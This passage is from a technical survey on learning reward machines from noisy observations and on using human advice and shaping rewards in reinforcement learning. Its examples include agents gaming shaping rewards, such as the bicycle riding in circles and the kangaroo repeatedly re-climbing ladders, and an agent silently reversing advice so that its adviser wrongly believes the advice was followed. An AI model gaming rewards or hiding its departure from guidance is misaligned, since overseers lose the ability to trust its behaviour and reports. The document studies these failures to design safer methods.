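Three methods for learning reward machines from imperfect observations show how an agent could handle such errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* covers noisy reward values. In its main example, the agent has to pick up equipment, find gold or platinum, and take it to a marketplace without stepping into a trap. The reward depends on the purity of the ore and on market prices, so the same label sequence might earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next, and no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both. Even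 when no two traces conflict, the smallest machine that fits them tends to be very large, because it encodes random differences in reward as if they were part of the task.

A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards at each step instead of a single number. The agent has no access to these distributions, but it has a bound ε_c on how far a reward can be from its mean, which might come from the stated tolerance of a measuring device. A machine is consistent with a trace if every reward in the trace is within ε_c of the machine's mean for that step.

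The search uses almost the same formula as JIRP, except that a real number o(p, ℓ), the mean reward for label ℓ in state p, replaces the true-or-false variables for the rewards. If the machine is in p when the agent reads ℓ and receives r, the formula requires |o(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε_c.

When a reward falls outside the bound, the agent first tries to shift the means without changing the machine's states or transitions. It searches for a new machine only if that fails. Afterwards, it sets each mean to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards recorded for that transition, which suits noise that is symmetric around the mean.

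This method converges to an optimal policy as long as large noise in one reward doesn't hide the difference between others. Suppose the reward for finishing the office errand varied between 20 and 180, while the penalties were exact. The noise bound would have to be 80, and an interval of 80 on either side of a mean can contain −50, −10 and 0. The agent could then fail to distinguish a penalty of 50 from no penalty.

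In the experiments, the agent learned the optimal policy in the mining task and in a farming task with a cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling. JIRP timed out in both. In the mining task, this happened because it kept trying to infer larger machines. A simpler method, which repeats each surprising trajectory and averages its rewards, was slower in the mining task, where the agent collected 20 repetitions. In the farming task, it got stuck trying to collect just five, because the same trajectory rarely occurs twice. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well.

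The method doesn't take advice, but support for it would be fairly easy to add. If an advice automaton rejects a sequence, the mean reward at the end of that sequence must not be positive, so the formula would require o(p, ℓ) ≤ 0 there. A reward above ε_c after a rejected sequence would then prove the advice wrong, and the agent could safely remove it after one contradiction. However, the agent would miss mistakes about rewards of ε_c or less.

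### When the agent is unsure what it saw

A bound of this kind doesn't help with labels, because a sensor either reports an event or misses it. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* shows how much damage one wrong label can do. An agent has to carry coffee to an office without crossing an obstacle, and its sensor falsely reports an obstacle in one cell on the safe route. If we ignore empty labels and repetitions, the safe route and a route through real obstacles both produce the labels coffee, obstacle, office. Only the safe route earns a reward, so no reward machine fits both. Other errors are harmless, such as mistaking water for coffee when the task accepts either.

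The agent in this method keeps a probability that each event is present in each cell. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every sensor reading, using the known rates at which the sensor reports an event when it is present and when it is absent. The agent treats an event as present if its probability is at least 0.5. The rest of the learning works as in JIRP.

Early traces may contain labels that the agent later considers wrong. The agent therefore learns with one fixed set of beliefs while it updates another in the background. When the two differ by more than a small threshold, it adopts the updated set and restarts learning, discarding its hypothesis, Q-tables and all counterexamples.

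The method does not use a human adviser. If it did, the agent would also have to restore any advice it had removed because of the old labels. It could do better still by storing the cells it visited, then relabeling past traces and checking all the advice against them.

The convergence theorem assumes that the agent's labels are correct from some episode onwards. The paper supports this assumption with plots of how the beliefs develop for hundreds of randomly chosen sensors, but does not prove it. A sensor is useless only if it reports an event equally often whether or not the event is present. A sensor that is always wrong is as good as a perfect one if the agent knows it is always wrong. On an office errand with coffee and mail, the agent took a median of 776,000 steps to learn the task with either of these two sensors.

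The largest test used 75 floor plans of houses, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. With four different models of the sensor, the agent needed a median of between 40,100 and 48,900 steps. With random beliefs that it never updated, it needed 189,900, excluding 12 floor plans on which the search for a machine took too long.

These tests were favourable to the method in two ways. The simulated sensors had exactly the error rates that the agent assumed, and the agent received readings about every cell at each step, not only the one it was in. The method also relies on events staying in the same place, so that errors average out over repeated readings. If the coffee machine moved around, old readings would mislead the agent.

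### Learning from doubtful traces

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that keeps the uncertainty about events in the traces and looks for a reward machine that explains most of the traces. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide which events really happened.

The agent first works out how likely each event is, given the sensor reading. For example, an office has 108 cells and two coffee machines, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent has reached it is only 65%, because most cells have no coffee and any of them can produce a false alarm. The agent therefore assigns a 65% probability to the reward machine having moved to the "has coffee" state and 35% to it not having moved. The policy is a neural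 network that receives these probabilities along with the agent's position.

To learn the machine, the agent turns each uncertain trace into ten definite ones by randomly sampling every event according to its probability. Each definite trace becomes an example of success, failure or an unfinished task. The agent knows how each episode ended, though it is unsure about the events along the way.

Each example has a penalty, which a machine incurs if it fails to explain that example. The penalty is higher for sequences that the agent has drawn more often. It is also scaled so that rare outcomes, such as early successes, still count. The search program looks for the machine with the lowest score:

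score = length of the machine's rules + penalties of the examples it doesn't explain.

Suppose that going to c before b ended the office episode in failure. The agent might have 40 examples in which the sequence d, c was a failure, and two in which it was a success because the sensor missed b. No machine can produce both outcomes for the same sequence. If each example a machine gets wrong adds a penalty of 1, the best machine matches the 40 failures and has a total penalty of 2. AdvisoRL and JIRP search for a machine that fits every stored trace, so their search would never end.

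Because a single surprising episode is no longer a good reason to learn a new machine, the agent averages over several. After each episode, it computes −log p, where p is the probability its machine assigned to how the episode actually ended. It searches for a new machine when the average of these values since the last search exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical p below about 55%. It also waits a minimum number of episodes between searches, and adopts the new machine only if it scores better than the current one.

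### How well Prob-IRM works

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks with randomly generated maps and three tasks in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a certain order. In the main experiments, they varied the noise only in the sensor for the first required event (two sensors in the task with coffee and mail). A report from an affected sensor was correct with probability 100%, 90% or 80%, depending on the noise level.

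They compared it with three alternatives: an agent with a correct, handwritten reward machine, an earlier learner called ISA that treats all labels as correct, and a neural network with memory but no reward machine. Most results are learning curves:

- Prob-IRM came close to the handwritten machine in nearly all tasks, although it took longer to learn in the office. It did worse in the hardest office task, visiting A, B, C and D in order, when reports were only 80% reliable.
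- ISA did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it, and it never learned the A-to-D task with a noisy sensor.
- The network with memory didn't reliably solve any office task, even without noise. It learned two of the three ball tasks, more slowly.

When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the correct, handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, false confidence that the agent has finished grows a little at each step, which can end an episode too early. This confidence grows more slowly with the learned machine.

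Longer tasks are a serious problem. With reports that were 80% reliable, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped drastically at five. If each of five real events appears in a sampled trace with probability 0.8, only 33% of those traces contain all five, even before counting false alarms. The search also becomes slow. In the A-to-D task at 80% reliability, it took 27% of the total training time on average and 75% in the worst case.

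The agent can also become too confident when it stays in the same place. In the coffee example, if it keeps walking into a wall and getting the same reading, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues say this had little practical effect in their experiments.

Finally, Prob-IRM is not guaranteed to stop changing its machine. Suppose the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B, the penalties for ignoring traces always add up to 10, and each transition carries a penalty of 6. After one success at each place, the penalty for ignoring B is 5, which is less than the penalty for adding a transition, so the machine accepts only A. After another success at B, the penalty is about 7 for ignoring B and about 3 for ignoring A, so the machine switches to accepting only B. This can continue forever, although in the long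 run the switches need more and more new episodes, and the hundredth machine takes about 500 million. Making the penalties for ignoring traces infinite would restore the guarantee, but the machine would then have to fit every trace again.

### Advice as a soft constraint

None of these three methods accepts human advice, but Prob-IRM's score could be extended to use it when the evidence is unreliable. Each piece of advice would have a penalty w, which is added to the score of any machine that violates it. With w = 0, the advice has no effect, and with an infinite w, it is a hard constraint, as in AdvisoRL before a contradiction. Any value in between makes it a soft constraint, which the search can violate given enough evidence against the advice.

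Suppose a machine that violates the advice "eventually b" gets a penalty of 8. One machine requires b and has length 10, and another ignores b and has length 7. The agent has k successes in which it didn't sense b. Only the second machine explains them, so each adds a penalty of 1 to the first. The first machine then scores 10 + k, and the second scores 7 + 8 = 15. The agent prefers the lower score, so it keeps following the advice through four such successes. The scores are equal at five, and at six the agent prefers the machine that ignores b. The advice remains in the score, so the agent can return to it if later evidence supports it.

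However, if the agent just counts contradictions, a fixed penalty only delays the problem. At a false contradiction rate of 2%, the agent will have collected about six false contradictions after 300 rewarded episodes, which is enough to overrule correct advice here. Scaling the penalties so that their total across all examples stays constant, as in Prob-IRM, works better because the 2% of false contradictions then keep roughly the same weight however long training lasts. But the agent may then never discover a mistake that shows up in only 1% of its successes, and its hypothesis could switch back and forth when the scores are close.

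AdvisoRL would also have to search in a different order. It tries one-state machines first and stops at the first size that works. With soft advice, it could stop at a one-state machine that violates the advice and incurs the penalty, even if a two-state machine that follows the advice has a better total score. Parac and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing up to ten states from the start and comparing scores.

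### Advisers who say how sure they are

A designer who is sure about b but only guessing about d should be able to give the two pieces of advice different weights. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) presents a method that lets advisers express such differences in certainty, although their advice is about which situations are worth reaching, not when the agent earns a reward.

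They represent an opinion with four numbers between 0 and 1: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a prior probability a. The first three must add up to 1. The opinion corresponds to the probability

P = b + a · u.

The more uncertain the adviser is, the closer P stays to the prior. Suppose an agent can move in four directions and the prior for each is 25%. An adviser who is certain that a move is bad (d = 1, u = 0) reduces its probability to 0. An adviser who only suspects that the move is bad (d = 0.1, u = 0.9) reduces its probability to 22.5%. Standard rules can combine several opinions into one.

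Dagenais and David illustrate the method with a vehicle crossing a frozen lake. The adviser gives a cell a value, such as −2 for a hole or +2 for the goal, and the agent adjusts the probabilities of moves into it from neighbouring cells. An adviser may be more certain about nearby cells, or better at recognising holes than goals.

The approach is intended for software engineering, where an agent has to find a long sequence of changes to a software model, for example to repair an inconsistent one. Dagenais and David tested it with simulated and real human guidance. They report that guidance substantially improved learning even when it was uncertain, and argue that an uncertain hint given early can be more useful than a certain one given late.

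A designer's stated confidence could also set the penalties for advice automata. If the designer is 90% sure of a piece of advice, the odds are 9 to 1, and the natural penalty is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With the contradiction rates from the earlier illustration, one contradiction counts ln(0.5/0.02) ≈ 3.2 against the advice. This exceeds the penalty, so the advice is overruled, which matches the drop in its probability from 90% to 26%.

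People may overstate their confidence, and their reliability is harder to estimate when the agent observes no reward. But as long as the agent can check the advice against rewards, moderate overconfidence does limited harm. If the designer claims to be 99% sure, the first contradiction lowers the probability that the advice is right to 80% and the second lowers it to 14%, so the agent needs one more contradiction to discard wrong advice. If the designer claims to be 100% sure, the advice carries an infinite penalty, and no number of contradictions can overrule it.

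## What if the advice comes as numerical rewards?

Advice automata contain no numbers, but many designers advise an agent by giving it extra points. If going to b seems like a good start, the agent gets a few points whenever it arrives there. It then learns from the sum

r′ = r + F,

where r is the true reward and F is the designer's shaping reward. Such advice is easy to give and takes effect at once, because the agent doesn't have to finish the errand before it receives something. However, the agent now maximises the sum, and the best policy for the sum may be a poor one for the true reward.

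### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known example is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

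*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for moving from the last position to the goal. A designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn an unlimited total by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal.

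Subtracting 3 points for every move away from the goal fixes this problem. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the advice.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher the more promising the state seems. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the shaping reward

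F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an episode passes through the states s0, s1, …, sT. If we discount each shaping reward and add them up, we get

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + … + γ^(T−1) (γΦ(sT) − Φ(sT−1)) = γ^T Φ(sT) − Φ(s0).

The potential of each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s0) remains. The agent can't influence that amount, because it is already in s0 when it makes its first choice.

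The same sum applies from any later state. The best return after taking action a in state s therefore becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

All actions in s lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best. The optimal policy is therefore the same with and without the advice, whatever numbers the designer chose, a property called policy invariance. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, a shaping reward that doesn't have this form may lead to a suboptimal policy.

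Suppose the designer in the office sets the potential to 0 in machine state q0, 30 in q1, 60 in q2 and 0 once the errand is over, and there is no discounting. The agent receives 30 points at b, another 30 at d, and then 100 − 60 = 40 at c. It still receives 100 points in total for the errand, but gets some of them earlier. It receives nothing for going back to b in q1, because the machine state doesn't change. If the designer instead gave a flat bonus of 20 for every arrival at b, an agent that kept stepping off b and back on would collect about 1,000 discounted points, even with a discount factor of 0.99.

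The condition on final states is easy to overlook. If a time limit ends the episode in q2 and the 60 points are not subtracted, the agent keeps them. If q2 had a potential of 150, the agent would then earn more by waiting there than by finishing the errand.

### What potentials demand of the adviser

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as it would without them if its Q-values started at the potentials. A wrong potential is therefore a wrong starting guess, which experience corrects. The correction can still take a long time, because policy invariance doesn't limit how much bad advice slows learning.

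The ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent can expect from there. Klassen points out that it would make learning easy, because the agent would only need to compare immediate rewards. But an adviser who knew these values would already have solved the task, so the adviser has to estimate them. For a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, a reasonable estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. If the agent must also collect numbered flags in order, the potential has to depend on how many it already has. The potentials for the office likewise require the designer to know that b comes before d.

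Potentials are also an awkward way to recommend an action. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an adviser who wants to encourage action a in state s. She gives that pair a potential of 1 and every other pair 0. When the agent takes the action, it moves from a potential of 1 to 0 and loses a point, so the advice discourages the action. To avoid this, she would have to raise the potentials of whatever comes next, which requires knowing where the action leads.

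Even well-chosen potentials may not help much in larger problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards. However, the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their scale, so they need less tuning.

### A guarantee that failed

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted advisers to be able to reward any behaviour they liked without losing policy invariance. In their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), the agent works out the potentials itself. It keeps a second table, Φ(s, a), and updates it after every step with the negative of the adviser's reward R_e:

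Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β (−R_e(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)).

Here a′ is the agent's next action and β is a learning rate. The agent computes its shaping reward from the current table as F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Once the table has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −R_e(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging gives F = R_e(s, a) on average, which is the reward the adviser intended.

Because these potentials depend on the action, shaping reduces the values of different actions in the same state by different amounts. The agent has to add the potential back before it compares the actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it should add the initial potential, Φ0(s, a), which means adding nothing if the table starts at 0.

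The first test used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the opposite corner from the start, and the adviser gave a point for every move right or down. An agent that received these points directly got worse over time because it learned to collect them in a loop, as the bicycle agent did. With DPBA, the agent learned much faster than without advice. On a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, DPBA also beat several other ways of giving the same advice.

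The two claims behind the method are hard to reconcile, though. If the agent receives the adviser's reward on average, it should end up maximising r + R_e, as the bicycle agent did. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof.

The potentials change during training, so the shaping rewards from a visit to (s, a) at time t onward add up to −Φt(s, a), the negative of the potential at that time. The proof used Φ0, which is correct only for the first step. Starting the table of potentials at 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

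Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2-by-2 grid, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a misleading adviser gives it 1 for each move away from the goal. If an agent next to the goal keeps stepping away and coming back, the adviser's rewards add up to 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.1 with the test's discount factor of 0.3, which is more than the 1 it would get for stepping into the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent with DPBA didn't reach the optimal policy, and more exploration didn't help.

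When the agent added the current potential Φt before comparing actions, it found the optimal policy. But with a good adviser, who rewarded moves towards the goal, it learned more slowly than without advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the Q-values lag behind Φ. Suppose Φ for a recommended action was −0.5 when the agent last updated its Q-value, which raised that value by 0.5. By the time the agent chooses, Φ has fallen to −0.8. Adding it leaves the action 0.3 below its true value, so the agent avoids the recommended action.

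Even without this delay, the correction would only restore the ordinary Q-values, and the advice would have no influence. Wiewiora showed that fixed potentials help because they act as starting values, but here all the starting values are 0.

### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the true reward only. In a separate table, A(s, a), it estimates how much the adviser would pay in the long run:

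A(s, a) ← A(s, a) + β (R_e(s, a) + γA(s′, a′) − A(s, a)).

This is the table from DPBA with the sign reversed. When the agent isn't exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξ A(s, a).

The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent is an ordinary learner. The advice has affected only which actions the agent tried, so the usual convergence guarantee applies if the agent keeps exploring.

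On the 2-by-2 grid, the agent with PIES found the optimal policy despite the misleading adviser, and learned slightly faster with the good one. On the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task, it learned faster with good advice than an agent without advice did. Behboudian and colleagues didn't test bad advice on these larger tasks.

They also chose C separately for each adviser. On the small grid, the best value was 5 for the misleading adviser and 50 for the good one, so the bad advice disappeared after five episodes and the good advice after 50. A designer who knew which advice was bad could leave it out. Without that knowledge, any fixed schedule will keep some bad advice too long or drop some good advice too early.

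### Learning when to follow the advice

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either the adviser's table or its own Q-values, then records the true return at the end. This is a two-armed bandit problem, in which the agent has to try both options to find out which gives the higher return.

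Standard bandit methods assume that each option's average reward stays the same. Here the agent's own policy starts badly and improves, so a mediocre adviser can look better at first. Satsangi and Behboudian illustrate this on a 20-by-20 grid where each step gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal in the far corner gives 100. "Friendly but sub-optimal" advice sends the agent east to a nearer exit that gives 5. Following it yields a total of about 3 after step penalties, compared with about 96 for going to the goal. But an untrained agent that wanders until the limit of 2,000 steps gets -200, so an agent that mostly chose the option with the higher past returns kept following the friendly advice.

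Satsangi and Behboudian propose three ways to avoid this:

- In LPIES, the agent picks either option with equal probability until the advice has a lower average return than its own policy, and then drops the advice for good.
- In RPIES, it also alternates at random, but drops the advice only when an optimistic estimate of the advice's future returns is below a pessimistic estimate of its own.
- In UPIES, it always picks the option with the higher optimistic estimate.

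RPIES and UPIES make their optimistic estimates with a small neural network that extrapolates past returns. The network can only predict returns that stay level or rise, so a few bad episodes don't make the agent abandon a policy that is still improving.

With the friendly advice, the agent using UPIES found the optimal policy almost as quickly as an agent without advice, while the agent using RPIES took longer. When the advice was to move away from the goal, LPIES discarded it from the start, and the other two methods lost a little time. All three sped up learning when the advice was good. UPIES also helped an agent learn the video game Pong, using advice from an agent that already knew how to play.

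The extrapolation assumes that returns never fall with practice, and that practising one option doesn't affect the other. Satsangi and Behboudian call these assumptions strong, and the second is doubtful because both options belong to the same learning agent. The agent may also drop advice that helped it learn faster, because its own policy should eventually outperform advice that falls slightly short of the optimum.

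### Learning how much each reward should count

A bandit judges all the advice at once, although an adviser may be right about some situations and wrong about others. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, give every combination of state and action its own weight z, so that the agent learns from

r + z(s, a) f(s, a),

where f is the adviser's shaping reward. A weight of 1 takes the advice as given, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it.

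The agent alternates between updating its policy and updating the weights. It first improves the policy using the weighted sum, then runs the new policy and looks only at the true rewards. It works backwards through the policy update to estimate how a slightly different weight would have changed the true return, and moves each weight in the direction that would have raised that return. In one of three versions, the weights are instead an input to the policy, which makes their effect easier to calculate.

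In the pole-balancing task, Hu and colleagues first gave the agent 0.1 points for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. Two versions of their method raised the average weight on this advice from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. Hu and colleagues then penalised the same pushes by 0.1. Agents that used this harmful advice as given, or received it through DPBA, did badly throughout. In the continuous version of the task, agents with learned weights kept the pole up for about 130 of a possible 200 steps with one version of the method, and about 180 with the other two. Their weights had become negative, so they were using the harmful advice in reverse. Agents that started a new run with these weights learned faster and ended up better than agents without advice.

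A single weight worked better than separate weights when the advice was all good or all bad, because the agent had less to learn. Separate weights worked best when the advice was helpful while the pole leaned right and harmful while it leaned left.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots, using a shaping reward that discouraged large forces. When the task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, the agent used less force at first, then more once it had learned that small forces earned less true reward.

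Unlike PIES, this method doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, because nothing makes the weights fade and the agent only approximates their effect. The agent also can't judge the advice until its true returns start to differ. If every episode so far has earned 0, changing a weight makes no visible difference. Satsangi and Behboudian add that the method doesn't account for an agent whose own policy is still improving, so friendly but mediocre advice could mislead it too, though they didn't test this directly.

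### When the adviser doesn't notice

An agent that can reverse advice without telling the adviser may mislead them about whether it followed the advice. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, showed this with Hu and colleagues' method on a simulated humanoid. The true reward favoured walking, but the human adviser preferred standing. The agent scored close to the optimum, while its weighted rewards favoured bent postures. Someone who saw only the score could easily conclude that the agent had followed the advice and that the advice had worked.

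Verma and colleagues propose that an agent should use preference trees to let its adviser check how far it follows the advice. The adviser compares two pictures of the humanoid at a time and chooses the better posture. The adviser then compares the winners in further rounds, as in a knockout tournament, until one remains. Removing the repeated entries leaves a tree with the favourite posture at the top.

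The researchers then run the tournament again with the same first-round pairs, but use the agent's weighted reward to choose the winners. If the two trees differ, the agent has departed from the advice. When the advice matched the true reward exactly, the trees were the same. When the advice was to stand upright, straight postures ranked high in the adviser's tree, but bent postures ranked high in the agent's.

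The researchers showed the second pair of trees to 20 people, all of whom recognised that the trees expressed different preferences. They then told the participants that the first tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether the second favoured a bent one, and 85% said it did. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the question suggested the answer. A stricter test would also include matching trees and ask people to describe the difference in their own words.

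The trees also show what the weighted reward favours, which is not necessarily what the agent does. A humanoid may rarely take some of the postures that its reward ranks highest, so the adviser would need to watch the agent as well.

### "On a ladder, go up"

Advice can also do harm when it is sensible in most situations but leaves out a condition. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its baby and no enemies interfere. The agent could learn this task almost perfectly by itself. The researchers added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" by raising the Q-value of going up. The agent began to climb down ladders so that it could climb up them again.

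The cause is the same as with the bicycle. In the researchers' main method, an update raises the Q-value of an advised action to at least a small margin δ above all the others. If the agent can leave a ladder and return to it in two steps, each return adds another δ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ladder's value can grow to about 50δ without any true reward. The advice does not include the condition that climbing is useful only if it brings the kangaroo closer to its baby.

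The measured harm was smaller than this description suggests. Golivand and colleagues had GPT-5 write three rules for playing well, then checked how many the trained agent followed. The agent followed all three without advice, with only the ladder rule, and with only a shaping reward. With the ladder rule and the shaping reward together, it followed two, so the advice did measurable harm only in combination. The test also measures agreement with GPT-5's rules, not points in the game.

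In a harder version of the game with a monkey, advice on request worked better than a fixed rule or shaping rewards. The agent followed one of four rules whether it had the ladder rule, shaping rewards, both or neither. In the researchers' main method, the agent instead asks an expert about the state where it is least sure what to do, up to three times in this game. When the expert named the best action, the agent followed three of the four rules. When the expert also said which facts about the situation mattered, it followed all four.

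In Seaquest, a game about a submarine, the same two kinds of answers raised agreement with the reference rules from 21% to 44% and 75%. A typical answer was to move up because oxygen is low. The agent can reuse this advice whenever oxygen is low, wherever the divers are. Stating the condition therefore lets the agent use the advice in more of the situations where it is valid, and keeps the agent from using it elsewhere.

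### Fading, reweighting or discarding

These methods differ in what reveals bad advice and in what the adviser can learn from the result:

| Method | Evidence against the advice | What happens to the advice | What the adviser can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed potentials | None needed | Experience gradually overrides it | Nothing |
| PIES | None needed | It fades on a schedule | Nothing |
| Shaping bandit | Following it earns less than the agent's own policy | The agent follows it less or drops it | That the agent now does better alone |
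| Learned weights | The true return improves when it counts for less | Its weight falls, possibly below 0 | Where the agent ignores or reverses it, if someone makes the weights readable |
| AdvisoRL | A positive reward that it ruled out | The agent removes the automaton | Which statement is false, with a trace that proves it |

AdvisoRL can give such a specific answer because its advice is a statement about the true reward. "Eventually b" is false if the agent earns a positive reward before reaching b. A bonus of 20 points for reaching b is not a statement about the true reward, so no single reward can contradict it. The agent can learn only whether the bonus helps, and it has to compare returns over many episodes to do so.

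Such a comparison can also have advantages. A single sensor error can make AdvisoRL discard correct advice, but it barely changes an average over many episodes. Comparing returns can also reveal advice that lowers the agent's return without ever leading to a contradiction, such as the advice behind the needless detour through d. This requires the agent to sometimes act without the advice and find the shorter route.

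Fading the advice limits the damage even when the agent can't measure it, but the adviser learns nothing and may give the same bad advice on the next task. An adviser who receives a trace that refutes the advice can correct the mistake. Learned weights could also help, for example by showing that the advice fails only when the pole leans left, but someone has to turn thousands of numbers into a form the adviser can understand.

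## What if there is no true reward to check the advice against?

AdvisoRL discards a piece of advice when the agent earns a reward that the advice had ruled out. This works only if the agent observes the true reward. In most applications, the rewards come from a program that a designer wrote, and the designer may have forgotten something.

Suppose the designer of the office errand doesn't want the agent to drive over a valuable rug between b and d, but forgets to program a penalty for it. The agent still earns 100 for every errand, so it learns a reward machine that predicts every reward correctly, and it drives over the rug every time. The designer's program is a proxy reward, which stands in for an objective the agent can't observe. More training doesn't help, because the program always gives a reward of 0 for driving over the rug.

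An agent can sometimes notice a faulty specification without outside help, such as when two pieces of advice contradict each other. But a contradiction proves a mistake only if the agent assumes that the errand is possible, and it doesn't show which piece is wrong. The rug is a harder case, because a program that leaves something out can still be consistent. To discover the omission, the agent needs a second source of information about what the designer wants. That source can also be wrong, so every method of this kind relies on some information that the agent cannot check.

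### What the designer tested

One such source is the situation in which the designer wrote the reward. Designers often test a reward function in a few environments and adjust it until the agent behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats this proxy reward as evidence about the intended reward, not as its definition. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on maps with dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. The tests show how the designer feels about grass but contain no information about lava.

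The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w* is the true reward and w̃ is the proxy, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · R(w̃, w*)).

Here R(w̃, w*) is the average true return of an agent that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. With β = 0, every proxy is equally likely, and with a large β, the designer almost always picks one of the best. The agent applies Bayes' rule to this formula to work out how likely each possible true reward is, given the proxy it received.

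Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each cell of dirt it crosses, either 1 or 3 for each cell of grass, and either 1 or 20 for each cell of lava. This gives four possible rewards, which the agent initially considers equally likely. The training map has two routes to the target, one over four cells of grass and one over eight cells of dirt. The designer writes a proxy that deducts 3 points for grass and 1 for lava, because she never thought about lava.

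With this proxy, the agent takes the dirt route. It would also take the dirt route with the proxy in which lava costs 20, and would cross the grass with the other two. If grass really costs 3, the dirt route costs 8 and the grass route costs 12. For β = 1, the probability that she writes this proxy is e^−8 / (2e^−8 + 2e^−12), or about 49.1%. If grass really costs 1, the grass route costs 4, and the probability falls to about 0.9%. The true cost of lava doesn't affect the probability, because neither route crosses lava.

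| True cost of grass | True cost of lava | Probability before the proxy | Probability after the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 49.1% |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 49.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 25% | 0.9% |

The agent now assigns a probability of 98% to a penalty of 3 for grass, but still only 50% to each possible penalty for lava, even though the proxy includes one. On a new map, it can reach the target over three cells of dirt and one of lava, or over seven cells of dirt. An agent that takes the proxy literally calculates total penalties of 4 and 7, so it drives through the lava. An agent that uses the probabilities in the table calculates an average penalty of 13.5 for the lava route, so it takes the dirt route.

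Averaging isn't always cautious enough. If the agent had started with only a 10% probability that lava carries a penalty of 20, the lava route would have an expected penalty of 5.9, and the agent would take that route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average is the same as planning with one average reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. Their agent instead draws several possible reward functions from its distribution and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward.

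Rewards have no natural zero, so worst-case planning needs a point of comparison. If the designer scores every route relative to one particular route, that route always scores 0, and a cautious agent takes it unless another route is better under every possible reward. In a preliminary test, comparing each route with typical behaviour in the training environment worked best.

### How far the designer's tests can be trusted

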